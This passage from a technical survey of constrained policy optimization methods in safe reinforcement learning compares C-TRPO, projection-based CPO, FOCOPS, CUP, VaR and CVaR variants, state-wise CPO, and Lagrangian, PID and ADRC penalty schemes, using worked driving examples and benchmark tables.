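The cost limit has no effect on CPO's update while a policy is well below it. CPO then often moves the policy right up to the limit, where a small error in the surrogate is enough to cause a violation. Recovering from a violation can also take many updates. Some later methods address these problems by changing the shape of the trust region or by updating the policy for reward and cost in separate steps. Others keep most of CPO's update but limit something other than average cost, such as the cost of the worst trips.

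### C-TRPO: a trust region that tightens near the limit

Milosevic and colleagues build the limit into the measure of distance between policies. Their method, C-TRPO (short for Constrained TRPO), maximises the surrogate return subject to a single condition:

average KL divergence + βB ≤ δ.

B is a barrier term that grows as the policy nears the limit, and β is its weight. Let m = d − J_C be the room left under the limit and u the predicted change in cost return. In the version that Milosevic and colleagues tested,

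B = u − (m − u) ln[m/(m − u)],

and B is infinite if u is greater than m. Every policy in the trust region is therefore predicted to meet the limit, and the update needs no separate cost constraint. A predicted rise of 0.01 gives a B of about 0.0001 when m is 0.5 and about 0.0011 when m is 0.05, so the same rise uses up ten times as much of δ near the limit.

For small changes, B is close to u²/(2m). The program can therefore add (β/m)bbᵀ to the curvature matrix H, where b is the cost gradient, and then take an ordinary TRPO step. This takes no more computation than CPO.

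In the two-weight example from "Computing a constrained update", raising the first weight adds to the cost and raising the second does not. With m = 0.05 and β = 1, the curvature of the first weight rises from 1 to 21, and C-TRPO takes the step (0.009, 0.195). CPO's step of (0.05, 0.194) used all the room under the limit, while C-TRPO's leaves 0.041 unused. C-TRPO's predicted gain in return is 0.205, compared with 0.244 for CPO. C-TRPO also raises the first weight less when the policy is far from the limit. With m = 0.3, it raises that weight by 0.042, while CPO raises it by 0.141.

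If the slopes stayed the same, each further update would use about a fifth of the remaining room. After ten updates the room would be about 0.006, and it would never reach zero. C-TRPO's barrier changes only how fast the policy approaches the limit. A barrier in the objective, which several penalty methods use, would keep the final policy some distance from the limit and permanently reduce its return.

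The right β depends on the units of cost. Multiplying all costs and the limit by 100 does not change CPO's step, but it makes this barrier 100 times as strong. In the example, the first weight would then rise by 0.0001 instead of 0.009. Milosevic and colleagues recommend β = 1 since higher values began to reduce the return, partly because B is noisier to estimate than the KL divergence. That advice applies to the cost scale of their benchmark, so a designer who assigns a cost of 100 to a lane departure would need a different β from one who assigns a cost of 1.

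### Recovery and guarantees in C-TRPO

If the policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps like CPO's until the cost return has fallen to a set fraction of the limit, which is 80% in the experiments. With a limit of 25, a policy whose cost return reaches 26 keeps recovering until it falls to 20 or below. Without this margin, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit, because the barrier penalises any change in cost, including a fall, and so slows movement in both directions near the limit.

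With exact quantities, a policy that starts within the limit would never leave it. The exact barrier depends on the new policy's true cost return, however, which nobody knows until the car has driven with that policy. C-TRPO substitutes the surrogate, and the worst case becomes

J_C(π_new) ≤ J_C(π) + u + √(2(δ − βB)) γε_C/(1 − γ)².

This is CPO's bound with a smaller δ, but the reduction can be slight. In the example with m = 0.05, δ − βB is 0.0191 instead of 0.02, which lowers the last term by only 2%. The room C-TRPO leaves under the limit matters more than this reduction.

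The practical barrier is also weaker than the theoretical one. The theory uses the distance from the old policy to the new one, which becomes infinite at the limit. The practical version uses the distance from the new policy to the old one, and with the formula above, B reaches only m at the limit and is infinite beyond it. If βm is less than δ, an update can land exactly on the limit, as in CPO.

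Milosevic and colleagues also prove that training converges to the best safe policy without leaving the safe set. If several safe policies tie for best, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy by C-TRPO's measure of distance. Their proof treats training as a continuous flow, with infinitely small updates and exact gradients. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, a network flexible enough to represent any policy, and policies that visit every state. A driving policy trained on recorded batches meets none of these conditions exactly, so the proof supports the design but does not guarantee that a real training run stays safe.

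### C-TRPO against CPO

Milosevic and colleagues trained both methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks limit a walking or running robot's speed, and four involve steering around hazards or staying inside boundaries. They trained each method five times per task, for 10 million steps each time. Total violation is the sum of the amounts by which a method exceeded the limit during training.

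| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Total violation, CPO | Total violation, C-TRPO | Return, CPO | Return, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 | 3,107 | 3,099 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 | 2,824 | 2,834 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 | 1,696 | 1,669 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 | 5,570 | 5,513 |
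| Racing car, circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Point robot, goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| Point robot, pushing | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Car, buttons | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

C-TRPO's returns were close to CPO's on most tasks. Its total violation was 70% to 91% lower than CPO's on three of the speed-limit tasks and 35% lower for the racing car. On the last three tasks, where robots move among scattered hazards, its total violation was within 4% of CPO's, and it finished above the benchmark's usual limit of 25. Milosevic and colleagues still class C-TRPO as probably safe on average across all eight tasks.

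C-TRPO's sensitivity to noisy cost estimates may explain the pattern, since speed is easier to measure at every step than contact with scattered hazards. For driving, C-TRPO therefore looks best suited to enforcing limits on speed or lane position when the starting policy already meets them. There is much less evidence that it would reduce collisions.

Part of the improvement comes from the recovery margin, which also reduced violations when Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO. C-TRPO without the margin still had a lower total violation than CPO with it, so the barrier helps on its own.

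### Projection-based CPO

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* separates the two aims. It first takes a plain TRPO step, ignoring cost. If the result is predicted to exceed the limit, it moves to the nearest policy predicted to meet it. In the notation of the CPO update,

x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max(0, [√(2δ/q) r + c]/s) H⁻¹b.

The first term is the TRPO step. The second lowers the predicted cost just enough to meet the limit, and is zero when the TRPO step already meets it.

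In the two-weight example, the TRPO step is always (0.141, 0.141), and the projection then lowers only the first weight:

| Excess c | CPO step | Projection step | Change in return, CPO | Change in return, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | (0.05, 0.194) | (0.05, 0.141) | +0.244 | +0.191 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | (−0.1, 0.141) | +0.073 | +0.041 |
| 0.19 | (−0.19, 0.062) | (−0.19, 0.141) | −0.128 | −0.049 |
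| 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.3, 0.141) | −0.2 | −0.159 |

CPO gains more return in the first two rows because it raises the second weight further, using the part of the trust region freed by the cost limit. The projection method loses less return in the last two rows. With an excess of 0.3, it is predicted to reach the limit in one update, while CPO's recovery step leaves an excess of 0.1. The projection method can do this because its projection may leave the trust region. Its last step has a KL divergence of 0.055, almost three times δ.

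When the starting policy meets the limit, the projection method has the same worst-case loss of return and worst-case violation as CPO, because projecting onto the safe set cannot move the policy further from where it started. When the starting policy is over the limit, δ in both bounds becomes δ + c²/(2s), so predictions are least reliable when the policy is furthest over the limit and most needs correcting. With an excess of 0.3, this expression equals 0.065, and both worst cases are 1.8 times as large.

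The formula above uses KL divergence to find the nearest policy. A second version uses Euclidean distance between weights, replacing H⁻¹b with b and s with bᵀb. In the paper's experiments, this version met the limits more reliably, but its return fluctuated more. One reason to prefer it is that a poor estimate of H cannot distort the correction to the cost.

Averaged over the paper's tasks, projection-based CPO had 3.5 times less violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Two of the tasks involve traffic. In one, a program controls the lights in a grid of streets and must not keep any light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In the other, it controls automated vehicles at a merge and must not hold human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. There, projection-based CPO had 5.42 times less violation than CPO. These limits concern fairness to other road users, so the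 results are weak evidence about crashes. The update size was also only 0.0001, which makes CPO's recovery steps very short and favours a method that can leave the trust region.

Milosevic and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off. On the half-cheetah task, projection-based CPO had a total violation of 81, compared with 1,142 for CPO, but its return was only 1,228, compared with 2,824. On the racing-car task, its return was 6.9, compared with 29.8 for CPO, and its total violation of 4,060 was higher than CPO's. The method seems most useful for a policy that starts well over its limit in a simulator, where a large corrective step cannot cause physical harm.

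### FOCOPS and CUP: ordinary gradients

CPO, C-TRPO and projection-based CPO all have to compute H⁻¹g or something similar. Belouadah and colleagues cite the computation this requires as a drawback of such methods, although the conjugate gradient method avoids a full matrix inversion. FOCOPS and CUP need only ordinary gradients, the kind used to train any neural network.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) in 2020. It begins by ignoring the network and asking which action probabilities would be best if they could be set separately in each state. For fixed prices ν on cost and λ on policy change, the answer has a simple form:

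π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp{[A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)]/λ}.

Suppose a car overtakes or waits with probability 0.5 each. Overtaking has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0.3, and waiting has the negatives of these values. With λ = 1 and no weight on cost (ν = 0), the target probability of overtaking rises to 0.60. With ν = 1, it falls to 0.45. FOCOPS then trains the network to match the target probabilities, which requires no curvature matrix.

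CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, follows the same two stages as projection-based CPO. The first improves the return. In practice, the second uses gradient steps to reduce

KL divergence from the improved policy + ν × surrogate cost.

In the two-weight example with c = −0.05, this lowers the first weight from 0.141 by ν. If ν is 0.091, CUP takes the same step as projection-based CPO. If ν has reached only 0.05, the first weight ends at 0.091, and the policy is predicted to exceed the limit by 0.041.

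FOCOPS and CUP both adjust ν gradually from one batch to the next, so it can lag behind the true cost, as in the primal-dual method, and CPO's bound on the violation does not apply to them. In Milosevic and colleagues' benchmark, CUP had a higher total violation than CPO on all eight tasks, and FOCOPS on seven. On the task where a point robot steers to a goal, the totals were 2,532 for CPO, 5,918 for FOCOPS and 11,716 for CUP. CUP also had the highest return on that task, 22.4 against 20.4 for CPO and 17.6 for FOCOPS, but its final cost was 45.2.

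These methods suit large driving networks trained in simulation, where reducing the computation per update matters and violations are harmless. On a real road, the extra violations would probably outweigh the benefit of the reduced computation.

### VaR-CPO: limiting how many trips go badly

All the methods so far limit the average cost. A designer may instead want at most 2% of trips to exceed some total cost, such as 30 seconds of following too closely. This requirement limits the *value at risk*, a quantile of the cost. Tangri and Calliess designed VaR-CPO for it in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, and renamed the method Canary later in 2026.

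Counting the trips over the threshold ℓ would make the requirement an ordinary average, but the program would then learn only from bad trips. VaR-CPO uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost instead. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most a share ε of trips can exceed ℓ if

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so ℓ must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The margin is larger here because the condition has to hold for every distribution with a finite variance.

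The car from the first section leaves the lane on the one trip in a hundred that starts in heavy rain. If those trips have a cost of 100 and all others have a cost of 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95. Only 1% of trips exceed a threshold of 50, so the policy meets a requirement that at most 2% do. But VaR-CPO rejects it because its condition requires a threshold of at least 70.6.

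The variance depends on the square of a trip's total cost, and each step's contribution to that square depends on the costs before it. VaR-CPO therefore includes the cost so far, y, in the state. Without discounting, a step with cost C adds C² + 2yC to the square. For costs of 1, 2 and 3, the additions are 1, 8 and 27, which sum to 36, the square of 6. With y in the state, the policy can also drive more carefully after a high-cost start to a trip.

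The rest of the update resembles CPO's, including the worst-case bound on how far an update can violate the new condition. That bound contains a factor of 1/ε, so it weakens as the requirement becomes stricter. When the mean cost is above ℓ, the Chebyshev condition is meaningless, so the method first lowers the mean.

In the tests where CPO mostly missed its 2% target, Tangri and Calliess also ran VaR-CPO and CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst trips. They ran each method 30 times on each task.

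| Task | Runs on target: CPO | CVaR-CPO | VaR-CPO | Return: CPO | CVaR-CPO | VaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 0% | 0% | 100% | 203 | 123 | 81 |
| Point robot among hazards | 0% | 87% | 87% | 12.1 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | 7% | 53% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

VaR-CPO was at least as reliable as the others on every task, but its return was 30% to 67% below CPO's. An early version of the paper, with five runs per task, reported no violations during training where the limit was achievable, but the larger test shows that the method can still miss its target.

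On the first two tasks, no run fully satisfied the Chebyshev condition, which requires the threshold to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. The threshold was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on the first task and 5.0 on the second. The runs still mostly met the 2% target because the condition is conservative.

How much data VaR-CPO needs depends on how often trips incur a cost. The relative variance of its estimates is roughly proportional to 1/(fN), where N is the number of trips and f is the share of them with any cost. If the cost is for close following and half of all trips include some, f is 0.5 and most batches are informative. If only crashes incur a cost, f is the crash rate, and VaR-CPO has no advantage over counting crashes. It therefore suits graded costs such as close following or harsh braking. It also suits designers who will accept much slower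 driving in exchange for reliability.

### Conditional value at risk: limiting the worst trips

A limit on value at risk controls how many trips exceed a threshold, but not by how much. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of trips. If the car in the rain example has a cost of 100 on 1% of trips, its CVaR is 100 at α = 0.01 and 8 at α = 0.125. A policy with a cost of 1 on every trip has the same mean cost, but its CVaR is 1 at both levels.

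Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, add a CVaR limit to the CPO update. They assume that total cost follows a normal distribution, which gives

CVaR ≈ μ + kσ,

where k depends on α and is about 1.65 for the α = 0.125 that they used. One network estimates the expected cost and another the expected squared cost, and TRC then replaces μ and σ with surrogates for the new policy. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the true CVaR under the normal assumption. It includes a penalty proportional to the largest total variation in any state, which TRC drops in practice, as CPO drops its own penalty.

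The assumption of a normal distribution can fail badly when crashes are rare. In the example of the car in the rain, the formula gives 17.4 at α = 0.125, more than twice the true value of 8. At α = 0.01, it gives 27.5 when the true value is 100. Tangri and Calliess found a similar error in their experiments, where a normal distribution with the same mean and variance understated the share of trips over the threshold by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

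In three simulated tasks, TRC kept its estimated CVaR between 0.016 and 0.019 per step, below the limit of 0.025. CPO's estimated CVaR was between 0.041 and 0.058. Kim and Oh calculated these values with the same normal-distribution formula, so the results can't show whether the assumption of normality holds.

TRC and CPO policies trained in a simulator were also run, without further training, on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, among obstacles. TRC hit an obstacle in none of 10 trials and CPO in 4 of 10, and TRC had the higher total reward, 12.5 against 3.2. This is encouraging, but ten trials without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

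CVaR suits requirements about severity, such as a limit on the average impact speed in the worst 1% of trips. Estimating it takes a lot of data because only a fraction α of trips falls in the tail. At α = 0.01, only ten trips in a batch of 1,000 count directly towards the estimate. TRC uses every trip, but to do so it assumes that the cumulative cost of a trip is normally distributed.

Reusing old data also reduces the amount of driving needed for training. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) extends TRC to recordings from earlier policies. Its error bound is proportional to the product of the new policy's distances from the policy that produced the recordings and from the current policy. A small update therefore keeps the error small even with old recordings, though older recordings require smaller updates. For still rarer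 events, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses extreme value statistics to model the extreme costs separately.

### State-wise CPO: limiting the worst moment

Some driving rules apply at every moment. A car must not follow another dangerously closely even for a second, no matter how long it has kept a safe gap. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note that a separate constraint for every step would be intractable on long trips, so they limit the expected maximum cost on a trip instead.

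To write this maximum as a sum, they add the highest cost so far to the state and charge only for increases. If the costs at four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the charges are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the maximum of 0.9. The usual surrogates and advantages then apply to the charges. For a trip of H + 1 steps, the update requires

surrogate maximum + 2(H + 1)ε_D√(δ/2) ≤ w,

where w is the limit and ε_D is the counterpart of ε_C for the charges. Unlike CPO, this condition includes the penalty for policy change, so if an update satisfies it exactly, the new policy's expected maximum is at most w. The penalty is large, however. For one minute of driving at ten steps a second and δ = 0.001, it is about 27ε_D. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the penalty alone would use up even the loosest possible limit unless ε_D is below 0.037.

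The formulation fits collision limits well. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the maximum cost is 1 on a trip with a crash and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a crash. Late crashes count as much as early ones, and the designer doesn't have to convert a crash rate into a discounted cost.

With graded costs, after one close call, further close calls on the same trip add nothing unless they are worse, so the limit does not discourage repeating them. A second limit on total cost would discourage repeats. The guarantee is also still an average over trips, so a policy can meet it while failing every time it rains.

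Zhao and colleagues argue that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. A follow-up, *Learn With Imagination* (2023), trains the policy with a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. The policy update limits the violations that would have happened without the filter, so that the policy can drive safely once the filter is removed. On a real road, this could prevent crashes while the car learns, provided the designer can already tell which actions are safe.

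## Learned penalty weights and how they compare

CPO recalculates ν, the penalty per unit of cost, from scratch at every update. The main alternatives, *primal-dual* or *Lagrangian* methods, adjust ν slightly from its previous value after each batch of trips. These methods need only a few more lines of code than ordinary reinforcement learning, and in the Safety Gym tests they kept to the cost limit much better than CPO did.

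### The primal-dual rule

After each batch, the program measures the cost return and sets

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a learning rate. It then improves the policy on the reward minus ν times the cost. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the policy step, and TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO.

Many programs divide the penalised objective by 1 + ν. At ν = 9, the reward then has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. Without the division, the cost gradient would have nine times its normal weight and could cause a destructively large step. Achiam also uses separate value networks for reward and cost, because a single network trained on the combined signal would be out of date whenever ν changed quickly.

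The right value of ν depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, ν must become ten times as large, and α must grow by the same factor for ν to reach its new value as quickly. CPO's step does not depend on the scale of the rewards. For learned penalties, Achiam proposes rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. This made the training curves nearly identical when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 on a task where a point robot steers to a goal.

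### Why the price lags and then overshoots

Suppose the cost return stays 5 above the limit and the learning rate α is 0.01. Each update raises the penalty weight ν by 0.05, so it takes 20 updates to raise ν by 1. With batches of 20,000 steps at ten steps a second, that is about 11 hours of driving with a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

The penalty weight ν then overshoots. In a simple model, the cost return rises by 1 per update when ν is 0, stays level when ν is 1 and falls by 1 when ν is 2. The policy starts exactly at the limit with ν = 0, and α is again 0.01.

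| Update | ν | Cost return relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | +10 |
| 31 | 2 | 0 |
| 47 | 1 | −10 |
| 63 | 0 | 0 |

At update 16 the penalty weight ν is correct, but the policy is 10 over the limit, so ν keeps rising. By the time the policy is back at the limit, ν is twice what it should be. The policy then becomes needlessly cautious, and the cycle repeats.

Real training is noisier, but Achiam found the same pattern in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons. The peaks in ν came a quarter of a cycle after the peaks in cost, as in the model. A larger α shortens the cycle and shrinks the swings. In the model, quadrupling α halves them. But on the robot task, a rate of 0.1 made ν jump between extremes, and the return fell.

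### PID control of the price

Engineers call the primal-dual rule *integral control*, because ν is proportional to the sum of all past excesses (as long as it stays above zero). A *PID controller*, the standard device for tasks such as holding a furnace at a set temperature, also responds to the present error and to its trend. Applied to the price of cost, it gives

ν = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of excesses + K_D × recent rise in cost).

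The three constants, called gains, set how strongly each term counts. With K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0, the cost return in the simple model peaks at 3.7 over the limit after nine updates, compared with 10 before. It then returns to the limit without dropping below it.

The running sum of the excess is still necessary because, with K_P = 0.2 alone, the model would settle at an excess of 5, where the penalty weight reaches the value of 1 needed to hold the cost steady (0.2 × 5 = 1). The K_D term raises the weight when the cost is climbing quickly, even before the policy reaches the limit.

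Achiam tested the proportional term with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, using learning rates K_I from 0.0001 to 1 and four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced the total violation over training on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. Adding the proportional term therefore gives designers a wider choice of workable learning rates but more gains to set.

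### Disturbance rejection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adjust the penalty weight with a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats every change in cost not due to ν as a disturbance, including noise and the effects of the policy's learning. An *observer*, a running estimate updated with each new measurement, tracks the disturbance so that the controller can cancel it.

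ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly towards that limit. If the cost is initially steady at 65, the limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, the target is 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. The final formula is essentially a PID rule applied to the distance from this moving target. The program sets the observer's gain based on how erratically the cost has been changing.

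The table shows the share of training during which the cost was over the limit in two of the paper's tasks.

| Task | Policy step | Primal-dual rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pushing a box | PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Car pushing a box | TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| Racing car steering to a goal | PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racing car steering to a goal | TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, but the results varied widely between runs. For the racing car with PPO, the standard deviation was over 20 percentage points for both PID and ADRC. The evidence is clearer for the box-pushing car with TRPO, where the standard deviation was 3 to 4 points.

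These rates do not measure how dangerous the violations were, because a policy hovering around its limit exceeds it about half the time, even if only slightly. For the box-pushing car with TRPO, the average violation size also fell, from 10.5 under the primal-dual rule to 7.3 with PID and 3.4 with ADRC.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the moving target. In a separate test on the racing car with PPO, ADRC's violation rate was 33%, rising to 65% without the moving target and to 54% without the observer's gain. The rate still depends on tuning, and it rose from 20% to 70% when Zhang and colleagues varied one of the remaining gains from 0.01 to 1.

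The moving target deliberately tolerates violations early in training. That is reasonable in a simulator but hard to justify on a road.

### CSPO: a correction that depends on the slope

CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, adds a temporary surcharge to ν whenever the policy is over the limit:

surcharge = κ × excess / ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient and κ is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. A steep gradient means that a small change in the weights removes a lot of cost, so a strong correction would overshoot. With an excess of 5 and κ = 0.3, the surcharge is 1.5 if the gradient has length 1 but only 0.06 if it has length 5. The primal-dual rule with α = 0.01 adds 0.05 to ν in both cases.

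The extra penalty is similar to the proportional term in a PID controller, but its strength adjusts automatically. Unlike that term, it applies only while the policy is over the limit, so it does not change which policy is best.

Belouadah and colleagues measured how many batches each method took to get back within the limit after a violation. On a task where a point robot steers to a goal, CSPO took 3.1 batches on average, PID 6.5 and PPO-Lagrangian 7.1. At ten steps a second, these averages equal 1.7, 3.6 and 3.9 hours of driving. For a hopping robot, the averages were 2.3, 9.5 and 20.7 batches, in the same order.

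APPO, which uses a simpler quadratic penalty, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five walking, running and swimming tasks where it was competitive, so adjusting for the slope does not always help. CSPO also needs a reliable cost gradient. Rare crashes are an extreme case of sparse cost, which the paper warns makes the gradient noisy.

### Steering towards the limit from both sides

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a learned penalty weight. They start from a proof that if every policy with the highest possible return exceeds the cost limit d, then the best policy within the limit has a cost return of exactly d. If its cost return were lower, one could mix in a little of a higher-return policy, gain reward and still meet the limit.

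Their update removes the part of the reward gradient that would change the cost, then adds a push towards the cost limit proportional to the policy's distance from it. In the two-weight example from "Computing a constrained update", the reward gradient is (1, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), so the reward part of the update is (0, 1). With a push strength of 1, the whole update is in the direction (−0.3, 1) when the policy is 0.3 over the limit and (0.05, 1) when it is 0.05 under.

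The method can therefore raise the cost of a safe policy by design, which makes sense only if a higher cost brings more reward. If the best driving policy has a cost return of 5 and the limit is 25, the method still pushes the cost towards 25, even though the extra harm brings no more reward.

Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit, but only for exact gradients. In their single test, a point robot steering to a goal earned a higher return with their method than with CRPO or ESPO, at a cost close to the limit. They did not compare their method with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. For a car, it would be safer to aim below the limit, because when the target equals the limit, noise often pushes the cost over it.

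### PPO's clipping

Most Lagrangian methods use PPO for the policy step because it needs only ordinary gradients. Let w = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) be the new probability of a recorded action divided by the old one, and let A be its advantage. TRPO's surrogate averages wA over the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, average

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

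instead. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it. In their tests, ε = 0.2 worked best.

For an action with an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +1, the objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that. With an advantage of −1, it is flat below 0.4. If an update makes the action with the positive advantage less likely, the minimum keeps the full loss, so later gradient steps can correct the mistake.

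Clipping stabilises learning in PPO. On seven simulated robots, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The best version with a penalty on KL divergence scored 0.74. It doubled the penalty weight when the divergence was well above a target and halved it when the divergence was well below, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts ν.

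Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not limit how far it moves, so it does not impose a trust region. One network produces the probabilities for every state, so a gradient step that improves the objective for other actions can also push this action's probability past 0.6. The clipped objective is flat there, so it provides no gradient to bring the probability back.

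The clip range also allows very different changes in steering, depending on which action the car took and how well it worked. For example, a policy's steering angle might have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. If the car steered 0.1 radians to the left of the mean angle and this worked well, the ratio for that action reaches 1.2 once the mean has moved about 1.2 degrees, which gives a KL divergence of 0.02. If the car steered exactly at the mean and this worked badly, the ratio falls to 0.8 only after the mean has moved 3.8 degrees, which gives a KL divergence of 0.22.

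Kuba and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 as evidence that PPO fails to limit its updates, whether measured by KL divergence or by probability ratios. In the later tests described above, Wang and colleagues also found that PPO regularly exceeded its own limit.

Some programs add a check on KL divergence. CSPO, for example, stops training on a batch when the average divergence exceeds 0.02, but it keeps the step that crossed this threshold. CPO's line search instead shortens a step that is too large before adopting it.

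Kuba and colleagues offer another justification for PPO with a proof of monotonic improvement that covers it when updates are exact. In PPO-Lagrangian, such a proof would apply to reward minus ν times cost. With ν = 2, an update that adds 3 to the return and 1 to the cost return improves this objective by 1, even if the policy is already over the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian therefore has no counterpart to CPO's bound on the violation.

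### CPO and Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym in 2019, and Achiam reports the experiments in full. Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper, so there is little reason to suspect bias against CPO.

The tests used 18 tasks in which a point, a car or a four-legged robot steered to goals, pressed buttons or pushed a box while avoiding hazards such as marked danger areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that would allow a car 2.5 seconds of danger in every 100 seconds, which is far looser than any acceptable limit on crashes.

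Each method had three runs per task. The point and car trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. Return and excess cost are measured at the end of training, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
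| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit on average, while CPO removed less than half of the excess. The Lagrangian methods also had lower costs during training, when CPO was supposed to have the advantage. Achiam states that this contradicts the 2017 results.

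Achiam attributes CPO's constraint violations to errors in its surrogate. A Lagrangian method is less exposed to these errors because it adjusts the penalty weight ν using measured costs. If the surrogate underestimates the cost at every update, the measured cost stays above the limit and ν keeps rising until the cost falls. CPO also uses the measured excess over the limit, but it relies on the surrogate to predict how much each step will reduce that excess.

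The low returns make the Lagrangian methods look less impressive. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was about the same as that of a policy that never reaches a goal, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5% of what PPO achieved without a limit. With the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 57% of PPO's return and barely exceeded the limit, while CPO matched PPO's return but exceeded the limit by 35% as much as PPO did. The experiments also left out CPO's failure predictor, and Achiam cautions that hand-tuning may not have produced the best results for any method.

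The cost rate is an imperfect measure of safety during training, because episodes far below the limit can offset episodes above it.

### Newer results on Safety-Gymnasium

Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO, C-TRPO and several Lagrangian methods on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, using the OmniSafe library. Each method had a cost limit of 25, five runs per task and 10 million training steps. The table shows the average return and cost over the last fifth of training for seven of the tasks, with the cost after the slash.

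| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| Car, buttons | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
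| Car, goal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Point robot, goal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO does much better here than in the 2019 results. Its largest excess over the limit is 8.3, and on most tasks its return is close to PPO-Lagrangian's. PPO-Lagrangian is still more accurate, with no excess above 1.8 on these seven tasks, although it ended 5.5 over the limit on a swimming-robot task not shown in the table. Its return on Hopper was also little more than a third of CPO's.

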